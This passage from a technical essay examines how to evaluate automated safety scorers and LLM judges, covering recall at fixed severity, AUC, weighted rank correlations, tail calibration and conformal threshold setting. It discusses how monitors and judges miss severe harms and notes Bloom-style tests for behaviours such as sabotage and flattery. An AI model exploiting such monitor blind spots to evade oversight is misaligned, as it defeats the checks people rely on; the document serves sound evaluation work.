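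Judges from the same developer also tended to make the same mistakes. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 correlated with each other at 0.93, more than any judge did with the reference, and both gave the pipeline case a 5. An evaluator who used Opus as the oracle for Sonnet would have recorded perfect agreement on that case.

One example can't show how often this happens, and Apollo Research says that a 7 would also have been a justifiable reference grade. The planted failures may differ from natural ones too. Still, the description of the smaller judges points in the same direction as the tests of Qwen and Phi. Claude Haiku 4.5 mainly failed by not flagging violations at all, and GPT-5.4 Mini identified them but discounted them heavily. (Correlations also differed between types of failure, by up to about 0.15 for the same judge.)

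### Judges that miss very little

Other judges miss few violations but raise many false alarms. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find safety violations by agents that remember earlier conversations, and a human annotator checked 855 pairs of responses. The judge's recall was between 0.95 and 1.00, but its precision was only 0.50 to 0.69. On the responses that drew on memory, it raised 112 false alarms and missed two violations. Because the judge overcounted violations, the paper treats its reported violation rate as an upper limit.

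A judge can also have high recall despite low agreement with humans. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge graded 100 counselling dialogues for harm on a scale from 1 to 5. Its kappa with the human annotators was only 0.33 to 0.39, but it recognised 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues that they considered harmful. This is reassuring about harm in general, but less so about severe harm. Any score of 2 or higher counted as recognising harm, so a judge that gave the most dangerous dialogues a 2 would have the same recall.

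Judges can err in different directions on the same task. *UDHRBench* (2026) had four models judge whether responses violate human rights and compared their verdicts with human labels. ChatGPT over-flagged, while Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly reported. Fanar missed between fourteen and twenty violations for each one it wrongly reported when the prompt contained no examples, and about five when examples were added. So an evaluator who finds that one judge over-flags can't assume that another judge will, or that the same judge will with a new prompt.

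*UDHRBench* also reports that one judge's safety filter caused it to refuse to score a disproportionate number of the violations. Because these cases have no score, they are normally left out of the correlation. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* advises against using content-filtered models to judge harmful material for this reason. If an evaluator has to use one, the safest rule is to count every refusal as a flag.

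These results are evidence against any general claim that language-model judges are lenient. But they don't justify relying on correlation, because evaluators in these studies learned how cautious a judge was by counting its misses and false alarms separately.

There is little direct evidence on how correlation relates to severe misses. Apollo Research reports correlation but not recall, while Gao and *When No Benchmark Exists* report misses but not rank correlation. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a medical study, measured both. It compared a jury of language models with panels of experts who had scored the same 300 diagnoses, and a second human panel re-scored 30 cases. The jury had a higher Spearman correlation with the experts than the second panel did, and a significantly lower probability of severe error. However, 30 cases provide only weak evidence about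 severe errors.

The best evidence in favour of correlation comes from Anthropic's *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool that generates test scenarios for a chosen behaviour, such as sabotage or flattery, and has a judge score from 1 to 10 how strongly a model shows it. The researchers labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared eleven judges with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human scores, at 0.86. They cared mainly about the extremes, because they count a behaviour as present from a score of 7, so they also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high ranges. The researchers found no systematic error in the few cases where one score was low and the other high.

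This result is expected if the judge's noise is smooth, and it counts against the view that a high correlation always hides a blind spot. But it comes from one judge and a small sample. Gupta and colleagues note that they refined their prompts by studying the mistakes of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which probably favoured those two. Anthropic's figures for the other judges include 0.47 for GPT-5, the oracle in *When No Benchmark Exists*, and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. Even if 20 of the 40 transcripts had been in the high range and Opus had caught all of them, its true miss rate could still have been as high as 14%.

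## Recall at a fixed severity

An evaluator who wants to know how many severe failures a scorer misses has to count them. Write Y for the oracle's severity and S for the scorer's value. For a severity cut c and an alarm threshold t,

recall = P(S ≥ t | Y ≥ c) and false-positive rate = P(S ≥ t | Y < c).

The evaluator chooses c on the oracle's scale and t on the scorer's. These are separate choices even if both scales run from 1 to 5. An evaluator could count grades 4 and 5 as severe but flag everything the scorer rates 3 or higher, which would also catch severe cases the scorer rates one grade too low.

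The evaluator can set a review budget b instead of a threshold and flag the highest-scoring fraction b of cases. This suits an evaluator with a finished batch and a fixed amount of oracle time. A monitor that must approve each action before the next one arrives needs a threshold, because it has no complete batch to rank. A budget also limits recall to b/π, where π is the base rate. If 2% of cases are severe and the oracle reads 1% of all cases, even a perfect scorer has a recall of 50%.

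### Why the cut comes first

Suppose a keyword rule and a small judge each flag 400 of 10,000 responses. The keyword rule is good at finding insults and threats, and the judge is better at recognising dangerous instructions.

| Severity cut | Severe responses | Found by the keyword rule | Found by the small judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 169 (84.5%) | 129 (64.5%) |
| 4 | 50 | 34 (68%) | 39 (78%) |
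| 5 | 10 | 2 (20%) | 9 (90%) |

If an evaluator requires 80% recall, the keyword rule passes only with the cut at 3 and the judge only with the cut at 5. An evaluator who chose the cut after seeing these results could approve either scorer. With the cut at 3, three quarters of the "severe" responses have a grade of exactly 3, so these responses outweigh the catastrophes, much as ordinary cases do in a rank correlation.

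The severity cutoff should depend on what the certificate covers. If it certifies that a model almost never gives usable instructions for a weapon, insults belong below the cutoff. The evaluator should record the cutoff before testing any scorer and publish the counts for every grade so that readers can calculate recall at other cutoffs.

Measuring recall on the same severe cases used to set the alarm threshold tends to overstate it. Suppose an evaluator sets the threshold just low enough to flag all 20 known severe cases. Recall on those cases is then 100% by construction, but a new severe case from the same source has a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of scoring below all of them and being missed. To avoid this bias, the evaluator can set the threshold on one group of severe cases and measure recall on another.

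### The price in false alarms

A scorer that flags every case has a recall of 100%, and one that flags a random 30% of cases has a recall and a false-positive rate of about 30%. So recall shows skill only if it is higher than the false-positive rate at the same threshold, and it is useful only if the oracle can check that many flagged cases.

Privacy researchers learned this with *membership inference attacks*, which try to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) criticises earlier papers for reporting precision and recall at thresholds equivalent to false-positive rates of 3% to 40%, which are too high to be useful. One attack found none of the training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which is worse than guessing. The paper recommends reporting recall at a fixed low false-positive rate, such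 as 0.1% or 0.001%.

Safety evaluators can borrow this practice, but for a different reason. *ImpMIA* (2025), which presents a newer attack, argues that false positives make a privacy attack unreliable, while misses typically do less harm. An attacker who identifies a few people with certainty has succeeded. For a safety certificate, misses are the main problem, and false alarms matter because someone has to read them. The evaluator should therefore set the false-positive rate according to how many flags the oracle can read. If it can read 10,000 flags from a million responses, the rate can be about 1%, and a limit of 0.1% would lower recall for no benefit.

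### AUC, partial AUC and precision

Many papers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, also written AUROC. Besides being the chance that a severe case outscores a non-severe one, the AUC is the average recall over all false-positive rates F from 0 to 1:

AUC = ∫ recall(F) dF.

The AUC averages recall over all false-positive rates with equal weight, so rates up to 1% get only 1% of the weight. A scorer that found no severe failures at false-positive rates below 1% and all of them at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99.

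Two scorers with the same AUC can therefore differ greatly at the thresholds an evaluator can afford. Suppose scorer C gives 80% of severe cases higher scores than any non-severe case, but cannot tell the other 20% from non-severe ones at all. Scorer D's values follow two bell curves of equal width, with the one for severe cases 1.81 standard deviations higher. Both have an AUC of 0.90. In a million responses, 1,000 of them severe, they would find the following:

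| False-positive rate | False alarms | Severe cases found by C | Severe cases found by D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 800 | 101 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 802 | 304 |
| 10% | 99,900 | 820 | 702 |
| 50% | 499,500 | 900 | 965 |

D overtakes C only at a false-positive rate of about 20%. At the $0.51 per record that Setia and colleagues paid, reading that many false alarms would cost about $100,000, compared with about $510 at a rate of 0.1%. An evaluator who relied on the AUC would think the two scorers equally good, although C finds eight times as many severe cases at the lowest rate in the table.

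Attacks on real classifiers can also have similar AUCs but very different recall. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack in *ImpMIA* and an older method called GradNorm both had an AUC of about 0.81. At a very low false-positive rate, the new attack found 2.76% of the training records, far more than GradNorm did. That may be a good result for an attacker, but a safety scorer with 2.76% recall would be useless. So an evaluator should check that even the scorer with the best recall at a low false-positive rate has high enough recall.

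*Partial AUC* averages recall only over low false-positive rates. *LeakBoost* (2026) uses it alongside recall at a fixed low rate, treats the full AUC as supplementary, and argues that summarising a range of rates is more stable. This helps in a small test. With 1,000 non-severe cases, a rate of 0.1% allows only one false alarm, so one oddly scored response can decide where the threshold falls. But partial AUC is still an average, and scorer D's average recall over rates from 0 to 1% is about 21%, twice its recall at 0.1%.

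Recall at a single rate has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out every other threshold. The first row of the table alone doesn't show that D eventually overtakes C. For this reason, *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* recommends also plotting the whole curve on logarithmic axes. On linear axes, all rates below 1% fall within the first hundredth of the plot's width.

*Precision*, the share of flagged cases that are severe, determines how many flags the oracle must read to find each severe case. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, C's precision is 44%, so the oracle reads a little over two flags per severe case. But precision doesn't count the severe cases that the scorer never flagged. In Gao's test, the judge with the highest precision missed most of the harmful responses. Precision also falls when the threshold is lowered to catch more. At a false-positive rate of 1%,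 C finds two more severe cases, but its precision drops to 7%.

### Rank correlations weighted towards the top

Another possible repair is to keep a rank correlation but give more weight to the top of the list. Researchers who compare search engines have tried this for years because they care most about which engines are best. In TREC 8, one of their annual competitions, a method that took less work than the full evaluation had a Kendall's tau of 0.733 with it. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, point out that tau was 0.955 among the ten worst engines but −0.378 among the ten best, where the method put most pairs in the wrong order.

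Their solution, *AP correlation*, takes its name from average precision, a standard measure of search quality. To compute it for a scorer, an evaluator would:

1. List the n cases in the scorer's order, with the highest score first.
2. For the case at each position i from 2 to n, count how many of the cases above it the oracle also ranks above it. Call this number C(i).
3. Divide C(i) by i − 1, the number of cases above it.
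4. Average these shares over the n − 1 positions, double the result and subtract 1.

In one formula,

AP correlation = (2/(n − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1.

If errors are spread evenly over the list, AP correlation equals tau on average. It is lower than tau if errors are more common near the top. In an example by Yilmaz and colleagues, two methods each rank eight items with a tau of 0.64. The method whose errors are among the best four items has an AP correlation of 0.24, while the method whose errors are among the worst four has an AP correlation of 0.77.

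AP correlation fails on the error that matters most to a safety evaluator, although its emphasis on the top of the ranking seems suited to the task. In the example of the five responses from the cake recipe to the nerve-agent instructions, the scorer's order, from most to least dangerous, is phishing email, insult, joke, recipe, nerve-agent instructions. The scorer places the insult, the joke and the recipe below only responses that the oracle also ranks higher, so each has a share of 1. The nerve-agent instructions have a share of 0. The average is 3/4, which gives an AP correlation of 0.5. Tau is only 0.2, so weighting the top makes the scorer look better.

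AP correlation is mainly sensitive to false alarms near the top of the scorer's list, because it compares each case only with the cases ranked above it. For every case after the first, it takes the fraction of the cases above it that the oracle also ranks above it, then averages these n − 1 fractions. Moving the most severe case to the bottom lowers only the last fraction, while moving the safest case to the top lowers all of them. In an otherwise correct list of 10,000 cases, the second error lowers AP correlation almost ten times as much as the first, although both lower tau equally.

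Vigna's *weighted tau* (2014, *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*) does better. It gives a case at rank r the weight 1/(r + 1), counting from 0 at the top, and weights each pair by the sum of its two cases' weights. Vigna computes the coefficient once with each list's ranks and averages the two results, so a catastrophe has a large weight in at least one of them.

He tested it on about four million English Wikipedia pages, ranked by different measures of how central each page is. Two of these measures, closeness and harmonic centrality, had a tau of 0.92, the highest of any pair, but their top-20 lists had no page in common. Harmonic centrality ranked the United States first, while closeness ranked a rural district in Iran first. The tau was high because the two measures agreed almost exactly on 89% of the pages. The weighted tau was 0.28, but with weights that fall off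 logarithmically it was 0.91, close to the ordinary tau, so the result depended heavily on the choice of weights.

*Rank-biased overlap* compares the tops of two lists directly. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) introduced it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists that may be incomplete or share only some items. If A(d) is the share of cases that the two lists' top d have in common,

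RBO = ((1 − p)/p) × Σ A(d) × p^d,

where the sum runs over all depths d. The *persistence* p lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives more weight to deeper parts of the lists. The average depth under these weights is 1/(1 − p), which is 10 for a p of 0.9 and 1,000 for a p of 0.999.

Scorers A and B from the earlier example show how much these measures differ. Out of 10,000 cases, A ranks the ten catastrophes as the safest and orders the rest perfectly. B orders the more severe half perfectly and the safer half at random.

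| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| AP correlation | 0.998 | 0.85 |
| Weighted tau | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.999 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of the top 1,000 | 99% | 100% |
| Overlap of the top 10 | 0% | 100% |

AP correlation still favours A by a wide margin. Weighted tau and rank-biased overlap correctly favour B, but their values are hard to interpret. A scorer that misordered 15% of all pairs, regardless of their position in the list, would also have a weighted tau of 0.70. If A missed the same ten catastrophes among a million cases, its weighted tau would be 0.80. In rank-biased overlap, the parameter p acts as a hidden severity cutoff, and A looks terrible or excellent depending on its value.

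Ties are another difficulty, because an oracle with five grades gives thousands of cases the same severity. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, warn against breaking ties by an arbitrary label such as a document's ID, which puts tied cases in the same order in both lists and inflates the overlap. They offer a version of rank-biased overlap that averages over all possible orders of the tied cases, which suits comparisons against a reference list such as the oracle's.

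### Do the best systems keep their places?

Tau can be high even when two rankings disagree at the top, and this happens even in ranking systems, the task that suits rank correlation best. In *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025) compared rankings of search systems based on GPT-4's relevance judgements with rankings based on human judgements, for five years of a competition. They also measured rank-biased overlap, setting its parameter p to 0.7 to concentrate on the first three or four systems. With NDCG, a common quality measure, tau rose from 0.80 in 2019 to 0.90 in 2020, while rank-biased overlap fell from 0.93 to 0.54.

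With another quality measure, average precision, the 2019 figures were 0.62 for tau, 0.49 for AP correlation and 0.11 for rank-biased overlap. These numbers are not on the same scale. Tau is about 0 for unrelated rankings, but *Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (2025) notes that zero is not the natural benchmark for many weighted coefficients. In 2019, 36 systems took part, and if they were ranked at random, rank-biased overlap with a p of 0.7 would be about 0.09 on average. The two rankings, at 0.11, therefore agreed on the best systems hardly more than they would by chance.

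Part of the disagreement probably comes from the search queries, because the human and GPT-4 judgements covered different ones, and the human judgements covered only 43 in 2019. The study also ranked a few dozen systems, while a safety scorer has to find severe cases among thousands. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat a tau of 0.9 as evidence that a cheap judge can identify the safest or most dangerous model.

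### Why the top 10% does not test the top 0.1%

Top-k overlap is the simplest of these measures and the closest to recall. If k is the number of severe failures and the oracle's ranking has no ties at the cut, it equals recall at a fixed severity with a budget of k cases. Yilmaz and colleagues object that two lists can overlap perfectly even if one reverses the order of the other's top cases. That order matters when choosing the best search engine but hardly matters for a certificate, because the oracle will evaluate all k cases anyway.

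Overlap and rank correlation can agree, as they did when *IR³* compared five reward models with reconstructed versions of them. Spearman's rho was 0.81 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.87, and the top-scoring 10% of responses overlapped by 89% to 93%, with a mean of 91%. The five models ranked in the same order on both measures. The overlap was much higher than the smooth-noise model predicts. At a rho of 0.89, that model gives an overlap of 69% for the top 10%, while the reward model with that rho had 93%. The reconstruction's errors must have been relatively rare near the top, so rank correlation understated the agreement there.

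But the overlap covered only the top of a reward scale, where the best responses are. If a reward model gives harmful responses low scores, the severe failures are at the bottom.

The top 10% is also far too wide to test rare failures. An overlap of 91% leaves about 9% of the top tenth unmatched, or 0.9% of all responses. If severe failures made up the most extreme 0.1%, the scorer could leave all of them out of its top tenth, along with eight times as many other responses, and still reach 91% overlap. Scorer A leaves all ten of its catastrophes out of its top tenth, and its top-10% overlap is 99%.

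To know how well a scorer catches the worst 0.1% of responses, an evaluator has to measure recall on those responses. This is practical when the oracle is a reward model, because it can score a million responses, which yields 1,000 of these cases. But a human expert who grades 1,000 random responses would find only about one.

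## Calibration in the tail

Suppose an oracle and a scorer both grade responses from 1 to 10. The scorer puts every response in the right order but compresses the scale:

| Oracle's grade | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's grade | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 | 6 | 6.6 |

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau between the scorer and the oracle are both 1. But with an alarm threshold of 7, the scorer flags nothing, so it misses every case the oracle rates 9 or 10.

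Other measures of ranking don't reveal the problem either. The AUC is 1 at every severity cut, and the scorer and the oracle have the same top ten responses. Pearson's correlation is also 1 because this compression is linear, so comparing Pearson's correlation with rho, which can expose scorer A, shows no gap here. In general, rho is 1 if the scorer's value is g(Y), where Y is the oracle's severity and g is any increasing function. But recall at an alarm threshold t is P(g(Y) ≥ t | Y ≥ c), which can be anything from 0 to 1 depending on g.

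Compression doesn't matter if an evaluator only reads the highest-scoring responses, but it does when someone relies on a fixed threshold. For example, a monitor might block every action that scores 7 or more, or an evaluator might report that no response reached 7. An evaluator who knew about the compression could lower the threshold to 6 and catch every 9 and 10 with no false alarms. To discover it, they would have to check the scorer's *calibration* by comparing its scores with the oracle's.

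### Judges that differ in level but not in correlation

Some of the judges in the tests above under-scored severe cases, but the clearest measurements of how far judges' scales can differ come from essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their Pearson correlations with the human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so judged by correlation alone they would have seemed nearly interchangeable. But on average the most lenient judge graded 30 points above the humans and the strictest 189 points below. On four sets of English essays, the highest and lowest judge averages differed by 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human graders differed by about 1%.

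Such differences matter a lot when there is a pass mark. With the mark at 600, and taking the human grades as correct, Nova Lite, one of the strictest judges, wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Adding a constant to its grades, estimated from 100 essays with human grades, reduced this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed 16% of all essays. The constant corrects the judge's average grade but not its disagreements with human graders about individual essays.

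Adding a constant to the scores can't undo compression either. The judges graded the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points too high on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points too low. Part of this is a statistical artefact, because errors in the human grades help determine which essays fall in the extreme groups. Sunkavalli therefore checked the English essays, using one human's grades to form the groups and the other's to measure the judges' errors. The compression remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in another. These figures may not carry over from essay quality to harm. But a harm judge that compressed its scale in this way would under-score the worst cases most, and a constant estimated from typical cases would leave much of that error in place.

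Strictness mattered less for deciding which judge agrees best with humans. In a preregistered test, Sunkavalli estimated each judge's strictness on half of the essays, corrected for it on the other half and ranked the judges again by weighted kappa. Sixteen pairs of judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was only 0.029, and chance alone could plausibly produce one of up to 0.107. The test could have missed effects smaller than that, so it doesn't rule out that strictness sometimes changes such a ranking.

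Comparisons go wrong if the scores being compared come from different judges. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judge models, each pair from the same provider, and strictness shifted every time, by up to 133 points. A safety evaluator who graded last year's model with the old judge and this year's with the new one could report an improvement that came entirely from the change of judge. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

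### From a score to a probability

An evaluator must convert a raw score into a probability before checking whether severe harm occurs as often as predicted. To do this, the evaluator has the oracle label a sample of responses, then calculates the share judged severe among responses with similar scores. If the oracle judged 30 of the 40 responses that scored about 6 to be severe, a score of 6 means a 75% chance of severe harm. A curve fitted to these shares gives the probabilities for scores in between.

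The resulting forecasts are calibrated if 75% of the responses with a forecast of 75% are severe, and likewise for every other probability. The evaluator should check this on new responses, because the curve was chosen to fit the old ones.

A scorer can look well calibrated on average even when its forecasts are badly wrong for the cases that matter. Suppose it gives 9,900 responses a 0.1% chance of severe harm and another 100 responses a 10% chance. The oracle finds 10 severe cases in the large group, about as many as forecast, and 40 in the small one. The gap between each group's forecast and actual rate, averaged over all 10,000 responses, is only about 0.3 percentage points, but the forecasts imply about 20 severe failures in total and the oracle found 50.

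A single probability per response is enough to forecast how often severe harm occurs, but not how bad it will be. Forecasting severity takes a probability distribution over all possible severities, which the evaluator can estimate from the same labelled sample. For example, if the oracle gave an 8 to half of the responses that the scorer rated about 6, a 9 to a quarter and a 10 to the other quarter, those shares are the forecast for the next response the scorer rates 6. If F(y) is the forecast probability that the severity is at most y, and Y is the true severity, ordinary calibration requires F(Y) to be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A tenth of all responses should therefore turn out worse than the 90th percentile of their own forecasts.

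### Two tests above a high threshold

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define calibration for extreme events through two conditions on the cases above a high threshold t:

- *Occurrence.* Cases above t are as frequent as the forecasts imply, so P(Y > t) equals the average of 1 − F(t). To check this, an evaluator divides the number of cases above t by the sum of their forecast chances over all cases. The example above gives 50/20, or 2.5, where 1 would be correct.
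- *Severity.* When a case does exceed t, it does so by about as much as forecast. The forecast chance that such a case is no worse than x is F_t(x) = (F(x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)). Among the cases above t, the values F_t(Y) should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the harms are worse than forecast.

Strictly, Allen and colleagues require both conditions to hold in the limit as t approaches the highest possible value. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) test them at a fixed threshold, which suits a safety evaluator who has already chosen a severity cut. With a five-grade oracle and the cut at 4, the severity condition holds when the share of 5s among all 4s and 5s matches the forecast.

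A forecaster can satisfy the occurrence condition but fail the severity condition by mixing up which cases are dangerous. In a simplified version of an example by Allen and colleagues, half of all prompts are risky and have severities that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 2. The other half are ordinary, and their severities follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A scorer uses the correct two distributions but labels each prompt risky or ordinary by coin toss.

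The scorer forecasts an average 0.34% chance of a severity above 10, which is exactly right because it labels the correct number of prompts risky. But 99% of the cases above 10 come from truly risky prompts, and the scorer labels half of those prompts ordinary. It therefore predicts that 7.7% of the cases above 10 will also exceed 14, when 13.5% do. An evaluator who checked only the number of severe failures would approve a scorer that mislabels half the risky prompts and underestimates the worst outcomes.

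The reverse can also happen. If the forecast chance of exceeding each high threshold is a tenth of the true chance, the factor of ten cancels out of F_t. The scorer then satisfies the severity condition but predicts only a tenth as many severe failures as occur.

Passing the ordinary calibration test does not guarantee either condition. Suppose true severities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a scorer picks at random, with equal odds, between forecasting an even spread from −1 to 1 and one from 0 to 2. The true severity always falls in the top half of the first forecast's range and the bottom half of the second's. Over many cases, the true severities are spread evenly across positions in the forecast range, so the scorer counts as calibrated. But it puts the chance of a severity above 0.9 at 5% half the time and 55% the other half, which averages to 30%, three times the true 10%.

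This scorer overestimates the danger. Allen and colleagues found the opposite error in real rainfall forecasts for 112 European weather stations. One common statistical correction of the raw forecasts, based on a logistic distribution, looked reliable by the usual checks but clearly underestimated extreme rain. Another, based on a distribution meant for extremes, did much better in the tail, although formal tests still showed some deviations. The first correction was about 1% better on the standard measure of average accuracy, so a forecaster who chose by that measure would have picked the wrong one for flood warnings.

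More powerful models don't necessarily solve this. Wessel and colleagues forecast British wind speeds with three kinds of model, from simple formulas to neural networks that generate whole distributions, and none was calibrated for extreme winds. Adding a penalty for tail errors during training could improve forecasts of extreme winds, but it worsened forecasts of ordinary ones. A safety evaluator might accept that tradeoff, since it hardly matters whether a harmless response has a forecast severity of 1.2 or 1.5.

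Tail calibration can't replace recall. A scorer that gave every response the same forecast, based on how often each severity occurs overall, would be calibrated in the tail. With a base rate of 0.5%, it would predict 50 severe failures in 10,000 responses, and there would be about 50. But it would be useless for flagging severe failures, because no threshold could separate those 50 responses from the rest.

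### Fitting a curve from the scorer to the oracle

If the scorer's order is right and its numbers are wrong, the natural repair is to learn the conversion from scorer to oracle. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, do this in four steps:

1. The scorer grades every response, and the oracle grades a small random sample of them.
2. The evaluator fits a curve f that predicts the oracle's grade from the scorer's and never decreases. Where the sample contradicts the scorer's order, the fit replaces the conflicting grades with their average.
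3. The evaluator applies f to all the scores, averages the results and corrects the average using the errors that f makes on labelled responses it was not fitted to.
4. For each new model or setting, the oracle grades another 50 to 200 responses, and the evaluator tests whether the average of Y − f(S) is zero. If it isn't, they refit the curve or decline to report an absolute level.

Suppose five labelled responses have scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and oracle grades of 1, 3, 2, 5 and 9. The oracle ranks the second and third responses in the opposite order from the scorer, so the curve gives both their average grade, 2.5. The fitted values are 1, 2.5, 2.5, 5 and 9. The response that scored 6 now has a value of 9, so it triggers an alarm set at 7.

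Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on the quality of answers, not their harmfulness. Five configurations of Llama models answered 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 as the oracle and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as the scorer. With the raw scores, the 95% confidence intervals for a model's average quality never contained the true value in 50 repetitions. After calibration and the correction in step 3, they contained it about 95% of the time. Here too, errors in the level of the scores mattered far less for comparing models than for estimating their average quality. The raw scores ordered 91% of pairs correctly, and the best calibrated version ordered 94% correctly.

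The audit in step 4 detected that the curve overestimated answer quality by 0.31, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a configuration instructed to give deliberately unhelpful answers. Three other configurations passed, so the evaluator could reuse the same curve for them.

Rare severe failures may be missing from the sample used to fit the curve. Every fitted value is an average of oracle grades, so none can be higher than the highest grade the oracle gave in that sample. Without the fifth response in the example, the curve ends at a score of 4, with a fitted value of 5, and is flat beyond that point. A catastrophe with a score of 6 therefore gets a 5. Calibration has made the scorer worse in this case, because an alarm threshold of 6 would have caught the catastrophe before calibration but misses it afterwards.

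This could easily happen, because a small random sample often contains no severe failures. Landesberg and Narayan provide a warning for scores outside the labelled range, but it applies when more than 5% of scores fall there, and severe failures would be much rarer than that.

An evaluator could add severe cases to the sample, but that distorts the curve unless they correct for it. In one of Landesberg and Narayan's experiments, about half the test cases were positive. When 70% of the labelled cases were positive, the estimate was 0.14 too high, and when only 30% were, it was 0.14 too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed close to the truth in both cases because it uses recall and the false-positive rate, which do not depend on how common positives are. Weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of selection also removes the distortion, but the evaluator has to know that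 chance. They know it if they sampled more heavily from the high scores, for example, but not if the severe cases came from a red team (people who attack the model to find its failures).

The audit can't be relied on to find the problem either, because it tests only the average error. If 0.5% of a new model's answers are catastrophes whose quality the curve overestimates by 0.8, the average error shifts by 0.004. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.2, an audit with 200 labels has a standard error of 0.014, more than three times the shift. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that passing the audit does not guarantee calibration in the tails and suggest checking the errors separately in each tenth of the scores. That would help if the catastrophes were concentrated in one tenth and the oracle labeled enough of them.

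### A threshold based on the worst cases

Another approach leaves the scorer's numbers alone and uses oracle labels to decide where the threshold should be. In Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, the quantity to control is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance. It is the average severity of the worst share 1 − β of cases:

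CVaR_β = (1/(1 − β)) ∫ q(p) dp, with p running from β to 1,

where q(p) is the severity that a share p of cases do not exceed. Suppose 1,000 cases have harm scores between 0 and 1. Of these, 900 score 0, 90 score 0.1 and 10 score 0.9. For β = 0.9 the worst tenth is the last 100 cases, and CVaR is (90 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9)/100 = 0.18. The 90th percentile is 0 and would stay at 0 however harmful those 100 cases became.

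The aim is to choose a threshold λ on the scorer so that, with 95% confidence, CVaR stays below a target α:

1. The model writes several responses to each of n prompts, and people rate the harm of every response.
2. For each possible λ, the evaluator keeps the responses that score below it and records the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt. If none remain, the model declines to answer, which counts as zero harm.
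3. The evaluator averages the worst share 1 − β of these n values and adds a safety margin of 1.645 × σ/√n. To get σ, they replace every value below the β quantile with that quantile, take the standard deviation and divide it by 1 − β.
4. Starting from the strictest λ, they loosen it for as long as the total stays at or below α.

In deployment, the model generates responses until one scores below the chosen λ. Step 2 records the worst response kept, so the guarantee holds for any way of choosing among the kept responses, including selection by the kind of reward model that caused problems for Wachi and colleagues.

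The guarantee holds regardless of how good the scorer is, but it requires the prompts in the labelled sample and in deployment to be independent draws from the same population, so it would not cover users who change their behaviour to get around the filter. It also requires that the scorer was not trained on the labelled sample. The version described here is only approximate for a finite number of prompts, and its proof assumes that human ratings are continuous, but grades from 1 to 5 are discrete. Chen and colleagues compare it with two more cautious versions that hold for any sample size but make the model reject more responses.

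The researchers tested the method with 10,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text from Llama 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts to set the threshold and the rest to check it. Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rated the responses in place of people. The scorers were copies of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on biased data, and their Spearman correlations with the original were 0.57, 0.68 and 0.78.

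CVaR stayed at or below the target for all three scorers. With a higher correlation, the model had to generate fewer responses on average before one passed. Correlation didn't affect whether the guarantee held, because the threshold is set using the ratings of the responses that pass. This is a sensible role for correlation, but retrained copies of one classifier probably have smoother errors than a scorer with a real blind spot. Scorer A ranks catastrophes as the safest cases, so a stricter threshold would remove the harmless responses first. If the catastrophes pushed CVaR above the target, the model would have to decline almost everything, despite the scorer's high rho.

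Severe failures too rare to push CVaR above the target would get through. Chen and colleagues controlled CVaR, the average harm over the worst prompts, for the worst half, quarter or tenth, with targets between 0.15 and 0.35. If one prompt in 1,000 led to the maximum harm of 1, it would add at most 0.01 to the average of the worst tenth. An evaluator worried about such prompts could set β to 0.999 to control the average over the worst 0.1%, but that is only six of the 6,000 prompts used to set the threshold, far too few for the normal approximation behind the safety margin.

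## Worst-slice error

Recall and tail calibration both average over severe cases, so they can look good even if a scorer misses one kind of harm completely. Suppose an evaluator collects 1,000 severe failures without the scorer's help and sorts them by harm category:

| Harm category | Severe failures | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 500 | 495 | 99% |
| Fraud | 300 | 294 | 98% |
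| Self-harm | 170 | 161 | 95% |
| Pathogen protocols | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

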